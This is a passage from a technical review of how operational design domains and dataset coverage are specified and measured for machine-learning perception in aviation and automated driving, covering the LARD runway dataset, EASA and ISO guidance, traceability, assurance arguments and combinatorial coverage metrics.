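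### The images outside the stated domain

Only 64% of the LARD training images that Dario and colleagues checked lay inside the landing cone, even though generating images from a specification should guarantee that they comply with it. The images they checked appear to be the training set without the five runways that Ducoffe and colleagues reserved for comparing synthetic with real images.

Neither paper explains the other 36%, but the sampling method probably does. Ducoffe and colleagues generated approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of each parameter's range, and a Gaussian distribution has no cut-off, so some values can fall outside the range. If each of the six parameters stays within its range 93% of the time, independently of the others, all six do so in only 0.93⁶, or about 65%, of images, which leaves about 35% outside the domain.

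The earlier quality analysis could hardly have caught this. Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions in three dimensions and observed that they span the whole cone, which is evidence of coverage but does not show that every position lies inside the cone. The plot also omits yaw, pitch and roll. A developer needs to check both that the data reach all parts of the domain and that each image belongs to it. The second check takes a few lines of code when the generator stores the aircraft's pose.

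Discarding the non-compliant images, as Dario and colleagues did, keeps the data consistent with the ODD, but it may not give the best detector. Bougacha and colleagues defined a margin around their domain in which parameters may reach up to twice their normal limits. They trained one detector with labels only on runways inside the domain, and it found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in the margin. A second detector, trained with labels on runways in the margin as well, found 7,808. Its average precision inside the domain was 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the first (the maximum is 1), mainly because every detection in the margin counted as a false alarm. The second detector scored slightly higher than the first when such detections were not penalised.

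This result is unsurprising once the limits are expressed in pixels. A runway seen from just outside the cone looks almost the same as one seen from just inside, and the detector has no access to the rule that separates them. The rule can also change. The 2023 cone allowed 10° of yaw, whereas the 2026 domain allows at least 18.5° at every distance, so the same image taken at 15° can be inside the domain now even though it was outside the cone in 2023.

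### Describing the domain through its data

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and co-authors classify the data points that a component can encounter by their relation to its ODD, then examine what each class requires of the design. Their example is a component used during take-off, with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The component's domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few take-off records from below sea level to train on, so the model inside the component has a smaller domain that starts at 0 feet.

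| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Well inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Corner case | Parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | A heavy cargo aircraft taking off at Mach 0.5 |
| Inlier | Belongs outside, but a data error moved it inside | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
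| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but belongs outside because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Giving the model its own domain is better than letting a shortage of data limit the system's. The component must still handle take-offs between −1,300 and 0 feet, so covering that range remains an explicit design task.

Novelty is the most troublesome category. In the example, the missing parameter is air temperature, so a check of altitude and speed will accept the point. Kaakai and co-authors observe that a runtime monitor may be unable to detect novelty data, because if the developers had known which feature to look for, they would have made it a parameter. The runway detector has the same weakness. Dario and colleagues corrupted images with heavy sensor noise, which left all six cone parameters unchanged, so a check of those parameters could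 not reject any image for its noise.

The scheme is less data-centric for cameras than its name suggests, because people still choose the parameters and the worked example has only two numbers, whereas an image has millions. The paper contains no experiment. Christensen and colleagues object that it also provides no way to derive a unique boundary from the data. Their own kernel method does, but it too works on operating parameters rather than pixels. Both methods can describe a dataset more exactly than a written checklist can, but neither predicts which images a model will get right.

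### The case against human-centred domains

Ryan and McDermid argue in their 2024 position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, that no refinement of the written ODD will close this gap. People describe roads, signs and weather, while a neural network's domain consists of arrays of numbers, and the two need not have similar boundaries. In one of their examples, a widely used detector labelled a mural on a building as a bus. They write that tightening the ODD or adding test cases will "at best" plug a few more holes, and that it may create false confidence.

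Ryan and McDermid propose interrogating the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Safety engineers would compare this domain with the written ODD, look for ways to mitigate any gaps elsewhere in the system, and retrain only when a gap is serious and no other measure handles it more effectively. They also warn against assuming that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, are the hard ones for a model.

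The runway results support that warning. Even the mildest sensor noise in the test raised the share of images with errors to 32%, more than the heaviest fog did.

Ryan and McDermid's proposed remedy is less convincing. Their "actual domain" is close to the model scope (the inputs that a model gets right), which nobody can map completely. To be useful in a safety analysis, the map also has to be translated back into conditions that people recognise, which reintroduces the vocabulary that Ryan and McDermid distrust. They call this translation a substantial challenge and say they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

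If they are right about the mismatch, a developer still needs the written ODD, because an operator can decide not to fly in fog but cannot decide to avoid a region of pixel space. However, the developer can no longer assume that the model will handle an input just because the input complies with the ODD. Developers can search, at least in part, for compliant inputs that the model fails to handle.

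One way to relate operating conditions to images is to break test results down by condition. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes an algorithm for datasets that lack labels for attributes such as weather and clothing. The algorithm generates these labels automatically to match a predefined ODD, then looks for subsets of the data on which the model performs poorly, allowing for errors in the generated labels. It can reveal that a detector with a good average score fails under one permitted condition, but it can miss weaknesses along dimensions that nobody defined.

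Another is to measure the mismatch between people and models directly. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed altered photographs to about 2,000 people to find how much change they tolerate before they stop recognising a car. The eight alterations included blur, frost, noise and changes in brightness. The amount of change is 0 if people cannot see it or if it improves the image. Otherwise it is

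$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

where VIF is an existing measure of how much visual information survives the alteration. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a $\Delta_v$ of 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a model's accuracy on images with frost up to that level must be no lower than on the originals. Tests of 13 image classifiers against such requirements found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

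This treats human perception as a minimum standard, which is a reasonable demand on a system that replaces a driver or pilot. It also gives a developer a numerical limit for frost or blur that doesn't depend on the model. It doesn't address errors like the one with the mural, where the model responded to something no person would mistake for a bus. Checking which concepts the model relies on is more promising for those errors. The developer can reuse the human limits for every new version of the model, but has to repeat these searches because the earlier test results don't carry over.

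## What standards require developers to show about the data

Once an ODD sets measurable limits for the images, people outside the project can check the developer's data against those limits. In aviation, the developer is an applicant who must convince an authority before the equipment enters service. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. In the car industry, ISO's safety standards call for a documented safety argument but don't specify who should receive it. A supplier normally shows it to the carmaker, which shows it to its own assessors and, where the law requires, to the authority that approves the vehicle.

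The documents for both industries name largely the same properties of data and leave nearly all the numerical limits to the developer.

### Where each document stands in December 2026

ISO 21448 is a full international standard for road vehicles, released in 2019 and revised in 2022. It deals with harm from a system that works as built but cannot cope with the situation, such as a camera-based detector blinded by glare. The developer must search for conditions that trigger such failures, set a limit for the remaining risk, and argue that the system meets it. Rabe points out in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026) that the standard has no explicit support for managing datasets.

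ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, fills much of that gap. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a provisional document with an initial term of three years. By the end of 2027, ISO must renew it, convert it into a full standard or withdraw it. Rabe also writes that current safety standards define no requirements for learned systems, but does not discuss ISO/PAS 8800, so the claim is out of date for cars.

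In aviation, the most detailed guidance is Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024. It lists objectives, most of them with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method that EASA expects to accept. The paper is not law, but EASA intends to turn it into rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The first proposal under that task, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 with a three-month consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 were both still proposals in September 2026.

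ED-324 and ARP6983 are two names for one aviation standard, which a joint committee of EUROCAE (a European body for aviation standards) and SAE has been preparing since 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development. An earlier schedule on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave mid-2027 for the standard's supporting information. An applicant should check for a published edition before citing the standard, because the requirements in a draft can change.

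The delay affects EASA's guidance too. EASA expects developers to take their ODD parameters from industry standards, and plans to refine its data requirements as the joint committee makes progress. For now, applicants must agree on many of the details with the authority case by case.

### The properties a dataset must have

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer maps each safety requirement and each part of the ODD to requirements for the dataset. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties from the specification that lead to further requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The developer then analyses what harm gaps in the data could cause, and repeats this analysis while specifying, designing and building the dataset, which can add requirements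 each time.

To be complete under this scheme, a dataset must cover weather, roads, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the input, and its metadata must be filled in.

The specification separates verification, which checks the dataset against its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic scenarios. A dataset can pass verification and still fail validation if the requirements were poor.

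Independence means that information must not leak from the training data into the test data. For safety-related applications, EASA says the two sets should have no data point in common. Read literally, this allows a developer to train on one video frame and test on the next, which shows the same pedestrian a fraction of a second later. For any camera data, the safer reading is that of Abbaspour and colleagues, who count such a split as a violation, along with taking all the data from the same streets in the same weather.

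EASA also says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data as a complement, but the first LARD test set was almost entirely synthetic.

### One requirement through EASA's objectives

The runway detector's yaw limit shows how EASA's objectives fit together.

Under EASA's DA-04, the applicant writes data quality requirements, which are checkable conditions that the dataset must meet. For yaw, the applicant might require that every image has a recorded yaw accurate to 0.1°, that the images are spread evenly from −10° to 10°, and that the test images show runways absent from the training set. EASA also asks for requirements on where the data comes from, how it is labelled and how it is protected against corruption.

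DM-07 requires the applicant to verify the data against the data requirements. For a simple parameter such as yaw, EASA expects a statistical comparison between the dataset and the specified distribution. LARD's Gaussian sampling makes small yaw angles common and angles near 10° rare, so it fails a requirement for an even spread but could pass one for a bell-shaped spread. EASA's definition calls for data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)", which doesn't settle which spread is right, so the applicant has to choose the distribution and defend it.

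EASA warns that checks of this kind may not be thorough enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background. A dataset with a perfect spread of yaw angles might show only runways surrounded by grass.

DM-08 requires the applicant to confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD, and to reassess the ODD itself. Good training data cannot make up for a test set that omits part of the ODD, such as yaw angles beyond 5°. The applicant can complete this step only after the final version of the model has passed its tests on the hardware that will run it.

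Under LM-16, the applicant evaluates the trained model's performance for every pair of ODD parameters. The landing cone's six parameters form 15 pairs, including yaw and distance. At 10° of yaw and 3 nautical miles, the runway is a few pixels wide and well off centre. A detector could fail there and still have a good average over the whole test set. Even checking every pair can miss a failure that occurs only when large yaw, long distance and steep roll combine.

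If the results are poor, the applicant may add data and retrain. EASA notes that this can invalidate the test set, because the applicant has now used it to improve the model. The applicant may then need a new, independent test set, which is expensive if it consists of real landings.

EASA does not fix the order of the data checks. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) check representativeness before completeness, because adding data to correct the frequencies also changes which combinations are present. Adding rare combinations also changes the frequencies, so their process is a loop that a developer should expect to repeat.

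### Properties without thresholds

EASA names the properties but rarely a number for any of them.

| Property | What EASA expects | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A review against the ODD, for example by dividing it into cells and counting the data points in each | The size of a cell and the minimum count |
| Representativeness | A comparison with the right distribution | The distribution and the tolerated difference |
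| Independence | No data points in common, for safety-related uses | Whether neighbouring frames or the same runway count as common |
| Correct labels | A search for annotation errors | The tolerated error rate |
| Performance on pairs | Results that cover every pair of parameters | How finely to divide each parameter and what score is enough |

A single minimum number of images would be hard to justify, since a hundred may be plenty for one condition and far too few for another. MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA managed, looked for concrete methods of assessing data. EASA concluded from it that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. Stefani and colleagues propose a scale for representativeness, from "excellent" to "fail", but stress that its boundaries are not regulatory limits.

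Applicants who can choose their own thresholds can choose lenient ones. As a safeguard, EASA says that applicants should set the requirements for a method before they use it, so that they cannot pick whichever test their data pass. An authority should therefore ask what each threshold is and when the applicant set it.

Thresholds are better derived from the harm that the system must prevent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, finds that current guidance doesn't explain how to turn a safety objective into a performance target for a model. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Losing the warning has minor severity because the pilots are also looking out, and failures of that severity are allowed at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Once this allowance is allocated among the parts of the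 system, the learned component's effective target is a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign only if enough of them contain a detection.

Suppose that a system must detect a sign in at least seven of 12 images to confirm it, and that a safety target limits the chance of missing the sign. If misses in different images are independent, the detector can miss the sign in about 8% of images and still meet the target. If a detector that misses a faded sign once misses it in all 12 images, the tolerable rate is 0.02%. The same safety target can therefore lead to required miss rates that differ by a factor of about 400. A developer who derives a threshold this way also needs data on how strongly errors in successive images are correlated.

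### Tracing conditions to data and data to conditions

Under EASA's data traceability requirement, the applicant must be able to trace each dataset to its source and reproduce every operation on it. Showing that the data cover the ODD requires separate links, which should connect every condition in the ODD to data and every item of data to a condition.

Rabe proposes a formal version. The ODD becomes a set $S$ of scenarios. Each scenario combines the vehicle's own possible motion, the possible motions of selected other road users, and an environment, such as a city street with at least 500 lux of light. Logical constraints remove meaningless combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway. A support function then assigns to each scenario $s$ the items in the dataset $D$ that are examples of it:

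$$\sigma(s) = \{\,d \in D : d \text{ is an example of } s\,\}$$

A scenario is missing from the data if $\sigma(s)$ is empty. An item is surplus if it belongs to no $\sigma(s)$. Rabe also wants to check that each scenario has enough items and that the items' distribution is unbiased, but does not specify how many items are enough.

For the robotaxi, whose ODD permits night driving only on streets with working lamps, part of the trace table might look like this:

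| Condition in the ODD | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day, light rain | 2,300 images, drives 20–24 | Linked |
| Night, dry, lamps working | 4,100 images, drives 12–19 | Linked |
| Night, light rain, lamps working | None | Missing |
| None | 640 images of unlit streets at night, drive 31 | Surplus |

The missing entry, rainy nights, is a coverage gap, so the developer has to record data on rainy nights or remove them from the ODD. The developer has to explain the surplus entry, unlit streets, before deciding what to do about it. The crew may have taken a wrong turn, or the lamps on a permitted street may often be broken, in which case the car will drive in the same darkness in service.

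Rabe's procedure saves computation by pruning data that isn't needed for the ODD. This is right for test data: if the ODD covers only lit streets, images of unlit ones would distort the score. Pruning training data is riskier, because examples from just outside the domain can help a detector inside it, as Bougacha and colleagues found with runways. In the abstract, Rabe promises large reductions in data with no loss of performance, but the paper's experiments on public driving datasets are listed as future work.

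The accuracy of a trace table also depends on its labels. If someone used a weather report to tag drives 12 to 19 as dry, some of the images may still show wet roads. When the developer changes the rain limit, they need to recheck every link that involves rain. EASA requires applicants to keep datasets under version control, and the ODD version belongs in the same record.

### An assurance argument for pedestrians at night

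An assurance argument links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. As an illustration, suppose the robotaxi's developer claims that, at night and inside the ODD, the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians within 40 metres.

| Step | Support | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A miss rate below 1% is low enough | Analysis of braking distance and of what the lidar would catch | Expert judgement, with calculations |
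| 2. The ODD lists every night-time condition that affects detection | Review by driving and machine learning specialists | Expert judgement |
| 3. The test images include every pair of those conditions | Trace table and counts | Evidence |
| 4. The conditions are as frequent in the test set as on the road | Comparison with last winter's fleet logs | Evidence for the match; expert judgement that the logs still apply |
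| 5. The test labels are correct | A second team relabels a random sample | Evidence |
| 6. The test and training images come from different drives and streets | Recording logs | Evidence |
| 7. The detector missed 12 of 3,000 pedestrians | Test report | Evidence |
| 8. At night the car drives only in the permitted conditions | Tests of the runtime monitor | Evidence |

Step 3 fails until the developer fills the gap in the trace table. Suppose the crew then records 40 pedestrians on rainy nights, who are included in the 3,000 in step 7, and the detector finds all 40. The overall miss rate is 0.4%, and if the misses are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.65%. That supports the claim for night driving as a whole. For rainy nights alone, 40 detections out of 40 show only that the miss rate is below about 7%, at the same confidence level. To show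 that it is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 rainy-night pedestrians without a miss.

Step 2 is the weakest, because a dataset built from the ODD's list cannot reveal what the list omits. EASA's remedy is to have experts in both the wider system and the learned component review the ODD's parameters, ranges and interdependencies. The developer should record who made each judgement and why. If the robotaxi later misses a pedestrian under a flickering lamp, investigators can use the record to tell whether the reviewers considered flicker and dismissed it or never thought of it.

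## Measuring whether the data contain every combination of conditions

The robotaxi's trace table combined only light and weather, so its developer could spot the missing rainy nights by eye. An ODD with ten attributes has millions of combinations, so the developer needs software to count them. The result depends heavily on whether the software counts each attribute separately or all of them in combination. One set of simulated flight records fills between 64% and 100% of the bins for each attribute but only about 3% of the full combinations.

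### Counting values, pairs and triples

To measure combinatorial coverage, a developer gives each attribute a short list of values and divides continuous attributes, such as rainfall, into ranges called bins. Let $F$ be the set of full combinations that the ODD permits, and $D$ the items in the dataset that lie inside the ODD. For a set $S$ of attributes, $\pi_S(d)$ keeps an item's values for those attributes and drops the rest. The $k$-way coverage is then

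$$C_k(D) = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k}\bigl|\{\pi_S(d) : d \in D\}\bigr|}{\sum_{|S|=k}\bigl|\{\pi_S(f) : f \in F\}\bigr|}$$

With $k=1$, this is single-attribute coverage, the share of permitted values that occur at least once. With $k=2$ it is pairwise coverage, and with $k=3$ it is the share of permitted triples. When $k$ equals the number of attributes, it is the share of permitted full combinations.

Take a pedestrian dataset with three two-valued attributes: light (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and view (clear or partly hidden). There are eight full combinations. Two scenes are enough to cover every value: a clear view on a dry day, and a partly hidden pedestrian on a rainy night. Covering every pair takes four:

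| Scene | Light | Weather | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clear |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Partly hidden |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Partly hidden |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Clear |

These four scenes cover all 12 pairs but leave out four of the eight combinations. One of those left out is the partly hidden pedestrian on a rainy night, which is probably the hardest. The set of two scenes includes that combination but covers only six pairs.

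The counts grow at very different rates. With ten attributes of five values each, they are:

| What is counted | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| Pairs | 45 × 5² | 1,125 |
| Triples | 120 × 5³ | 15,000 |
| Full combinations | 5¹⁰ | 9,765,625 |

Ten attributes with five values each form 9.8 million combinations. No fleet could deliberately record them all, so developers settle for less. The same attributes form only 1,125 pairs of values, and one image contains 45 of them, so a well-chosen dataset can cover every pair with far fewer than 1,125 images. It needs at least 25, because any two attributes have 25 pairs of values between them. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, write that most coverage arguments treat factors singly or at most two or three together. *Leveraging combinatorial testing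 for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies this approach to images, both to design test sets and to find where an existing dataset lacks data.

The flight records are 1.97 million rows from simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Stefani and colleagues checked three attributes one at a time, with 100 bins each. The rows filled every bin for the time to closest approach, 90% for relative altitude and 64% for the aircraft's own vertical rate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, a separate paper by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), counted full combinations of the same three attributes, with somewhat different ranges and bins. The rows filled 6,455 of 192,000 combinations of bins, or 3.36%. The simulations had not been designed for coverage, and most rows repeated combinations found in other rows.

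### Adding weights and removing impossible combinations

One example of a combination may be too few, and some combinations matter more than others. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore give each value a weight. The number of examples that a combination needs is the product of its values' weights. If night has weight 3 and rain has weight 2, the developer needs six rainy-night images. Their measure is

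$$\mathrm{cov}_k(D) = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k}\sum_{c}\min\bigl(N_S(c),\,w_S(c)\bigr)}{\sum_{|S|=k}\sum_{c} w_S(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the possible combinations for the attributes in $S$, $N_S(c)$ is the number of items with that combination, and $w_S(c)$ is the number required. Because of the minimum, a seventh rainy-night image adds nothing to that pair's score, and a million sunny images cannot make up for a gap elsewhere. The word "projection" refers to dropping all but $k$ attributes, much as a shadow drops one dimension of an object.

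The denominator of the coverage measure leaves out combinations that cannot occur. In their prototype, Cheng and colleagues described road scenes by weather (three values) and five two-valued conditions, such as the number of lanes and the lane the car is in. A car cannot be in the second lane of a one-lane road, so the 96 full combinations fall to 72 and the 70 pairs of values fall to 69. Starting from five images, the tool repeatedly searched for the scene that would add the most missing pairs and rendered it in a simulator. After six more images, the dataset covered all 69 pairs, but its 11 images can contain at most 11 of the 72 full combinations.

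For 20 conditions with three values each, the paper gives 10,260 triples, but its formula gives 30,780. The first figure looks like a mistake, which matters to anyone checking their own software against the paper.

Physics can remove more combinations than simple rules can. In the collision-avoidance study, Stefani and colleagues calculated the greatest height difference $h_{\max}$, in feet, from which two aircraft could still come dangerously close within $\tau$ seconds:

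$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)$$

Here a height difference of 100 feet counts as a near miss, and the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. With 10 seconds left, a pair more than 633 feet apart in height therefore cannot have a near miss. Removing such cells, along with those in which the aircraft are already moving apart, cut the total from 192,000 to 76,416. Coverage then fell from 3.36% to 2.62% because more than two-thirds of the filled cells were removed. The lower score is more useful to the developer because the software also lists the remaining empty cells, each of which is a scenario to simulate next.

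### Coverage of recorded driving

A table of attributes describes weather and roads well, but it is less suited to describing how several road users move in relation to each other. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) instead measures coverage of scenarios, such as another car cutting in ahead. It uses two types of metric for questions that a single score would mix up. Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios include all relevant aspects of the ODD, and Type II measures whether they account for everything in the recordings.

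For Type I, each scenario belongs to a category and carries tags, such as "truck" or "decelerating". The developer chooses how many scenarios, $n$, each pairing of a tag $t$ with a category $c$ needs. If the data contain $m_{tc}$ of them, the score is

$$\text{Type I coverage} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t,\,c}\min\left(1,\ \frac{m_{tc}}{n}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of pairings. For Type II, the simplest score is the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario. Other versions count the nearby road users that take part in a scenario.

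De Gelder and colleagues tested both types on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. Software found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, and the researchers used 18 tags. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so Type I coverage was 100% for $n=10$. For $n=100$, their counts give 96.6%, because some combinations are rare. One category of lane changes, for example, contains only 12 scenarios in which a surrounding vehicle moves to the right. The tags cover only the type, position, relative speed and movement of vehicles, not weather or light, so a perfect score does not show that the recordings include rain or darkness.

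Type II coverage was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the moments, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions, often because none was nearby. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100%. (The ego vehicle is the one from whose position the scene is described.) They warn that very general categories can produce full coverage while missing the movements that matter. False detections of scenarios can also raise coverage.

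Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each traffic scene as a graph, with road users as nodes and relations such as "following" or "opposite" as links, so the same method can handle a scene with two cars or twenty. Their software searches real and simulated scenes, the real ones from the Argoverse 2.0 dataset, for small patterns defined by experts. It then calculates the share of road users that belong to a pattern.

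Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, used a similar representation for nuPlan, a public driving dataset. They took a snapshot every half second, which gave 72,480 scenes from Boston and 179,144 from Singapore, together about 35 hours of driving. They then searched each scene for nine patterns, including entering a roundabout, approaching a pedestrian crossing and having a vehicle ahead. A scene's coverage depends on $c(s)$, the number of training scenes with exactly the same set of patterns:

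$$\mathrm{Coverage}(s) = \frac{\min(n, c(s))}{n}$$

If a developer requires 1,000 examples of a car leaving a roundabout with another car behind it and the training data contain 250, that combination scores 0.25. The patterns can occur together, so the measure detects rare combinations of common situations. The nine patterns do not include weather or light.

Nuro, a Californian developer of self-driving vehicles, described its process for checking what its data contain in *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper written with Stanford researchers. Its checklist has 95 types of conflict, such as rear-end near-collisions, taken from a large American study of ordinary drivers. Software uses signals such as sudden braking to cut ten-second clips from the camera footage, and people mark which conflicts each clip contains. Human labelling is too expensive for a whole fleet, so the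 developers use these labels to train a large vision-language model, which then labels many more clips. A much smaller model learns to reproduce those labels from features that the vehicle's perception system has already computed. Nuro also creates scenes for conditions missing from its data. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), a company article, shows one generated from a text description.

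This process makes it practical to check a fleet's recordings continuously, but the score depends on the labels. Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that the small model can inherit biases from the larger one. The small model also uses the perception system's own features. If that system barely registers pedestrians in dark clothing, the small model may not recognise conflicts that involve them, and the coverage report would be least reliable for the people the vehicle is most likely to miss.

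### Measuring coverage by shape and distance

Geometric measures treat each recording as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, so they do not need fixed bins. Like the kernel method for deriving an ODD from records, they require meaningful distances between an attribute's values.

One measure is the share of the ODD's volume that lies inside the convex hull of the points. Its main fault is that it ignores density. On a chart of rainfall against speed, four recordings at the corners give 100% coverage even if nobody recorded anything in between. New recordings inside the hull never change the score. Calculating the hull also takes a lot of computation when there are many attributes.

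A second measure is the total volume of spheres centred on the data points, but the result depends on the radius and can exceed 100%. Suppose an ODD permits rain from 0 to 2.5 mm/h, and the only recordings are at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 mm/h. With a radius of 0.5, each recording covers a range 1 mm/h wide. The sum is 3 mm/h, or 120% of the permitted range, although the three ranges overlap and together cover only 48%. Counting overlaps only once corrects the sum, but the result still depends on the radius. For the same three recordings, a radius of 0.1 gives 16% and a radius of 1.5 gives 100%.

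Kernel density estimation also places a bump on each of the $N$ points, but it averages the bumps:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h(x - x_i)$$

Here $K_h$ is a bump of width $h$. The developer treats a part of the ODD as covered if $\hat{f}$ exceeds a threshold there. This method finds sparse regions inside the data, which the hull cannot do, and Stefani and colleagues report that earlier work found it more scalable than the hull or the spheres. But someone still has to choose the width and the threshold. Because the estimate divides by $N$, adding 10,000 daytime recordings also lowers the estimated density at night, so night driving may drop below the threshold even though the night images are unchanged.

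### How a high score can mislead

A developer can raise a coverage score without recording any new data by making the bins wider. If ten attributes have ten values each, there are 4,500 pairs of values to cover. Merging neighbouring values to leave five per attribute reduces this to 1,125, and one image in drizzle at 0.1 mm/h may then count for all light rain. Very narrow bins create more cells than anyone can fill, so the developer needs a reason for the chosen width. In the collision-avoidance study, the altitude bins were 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. For a camera, a sensible bin width might be the largest change in distance or brightness that leaves the detector's error rate about the same.

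Wrong condition labels matter most in rare cells. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 images of dry nights and none of rainy ones, and the labelling software mistakes dry for rain in 1% of cases. The rainy-night cell then contains about 50 images, enough to meet a minimum of 30, but all of them show dry streets. The count hides the gap even though 99% of the labels are correct. Because rare cells contain few images, a person can check all of them by hand, which is a better use of time than checking a random sample of the whole dataset.

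Near-duplicate frames also inflate the counts. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 120 views of the same pedestrian in four seconds, enough to meet a requirement for 100 images. At Braat and colleagues' rate of two snapshots a second, a car that waits at a junction for a minute adds 120 scenes. Counting distinct pedestrians, drives or encounters gives a more accurate figure than counting frames.

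Impossible combinations lower the coverage score if they stay in the denominator. The developer can then never reach 100% and may get used to treating every gap as harmless. But in removing them, the developer may also remove combinations that do occur. For example, a rule might exclude "no rain, wet road" as a contradiction, even though roads stay wet just after a shower.

The collision-avoidance study made two cuts of this kind that deserve scrutiny. It excluded encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically as not critical. But a wrong instruction from the system could send a descending aircraft back up towards the intruder, so a tester would want some of those encounters in the set. The study also reduced about 55 million cells to 192,000, partly by using a single bin for the intruder's vertical rate, because the intruder always flew level in these simulations. Even 100%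 coverage of the reduced space would leave out every encounter with a climbing or descending intruder.

A model can still fail in a cell that the test data cover. If a detector misses 30% of pedestrians under some combination of conditions, a single test image has a 70% chance of showing no problem. With ten independent images, the chance that none shows a problem falls to about 3%. Stefani and colleagues accept that a covered cell shows only that the region was tested, not that the model behaved correctly there. In a framework they borrow from software testing, a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, triggers an internal error and lets that error affect the output, and filling a cell achieves only the first of these steps.

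Some developers therefore map results as well as coverage. Waabi, a self-driving vehicle developer, has a testing framework called GUARD that estimates which combinations of scenario parameters cause a vehicle to meet or violate a safety requirement. When Waabi compares two versions of its software, the map shows the combinations where the newer one has started to fail.

### Whether higher coverage means fewer errors

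Coverage needs to be measured separately for the training data and the test data. Better coverage in the training data might make a detector more accurate. A test set with better coverage can reveal errors that the old one missed, so the measured error rate may rise even though the detector has not changed.

The evidence for training data is indirect. Braat and colleagues multiplied the coverage of a scene by one minus its complexity, and reported that the result correlated with a trained planner's performance. A planner chooses the vehicle's path after other software has located the surrounding objects, so the study did not test perception. The score also depends on complexity, and simple scenes may be easier to drive whatever the training data contain.

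In *Test-Time Coverage*, Chang, Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA changed the training data, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They used AI models to turn video from a target city into short statements such as "pedestrian crosses crosswalk", then chose training clips in which these statements occurred about as often as in the target city. For the first city, Pittsburgh, they report coverage of 54.4%, compared with 20.4% for an existing method that selects a diverse set of clips without using data from the target city. Their selection contained 732 training examples that closely resembled a test example, against 42 for the existing method. When they added Singapore as the third city, the gap in the number of such examples was much smaller, at 47 to 19.

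Chang and colleagues report that systems trained on data their method selected also drove better than those trained on data selected by the existing methods. However, their method matched frequencies as well as filling gaps, so coverage alone may not explain the improvement. They tested end-to-end driving, in which a single model plans a path from camera images, and a better path does not prove that the model detected more pedestrians.

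A direct test would be to train the same detector on several datasets of equal size that differ in pairwise coverage, then compare how many pedestrians it misses in each condition on a separate test set. Without such results, nobody can justify a threshold such as "95% of pairs" by the errors it prevents.

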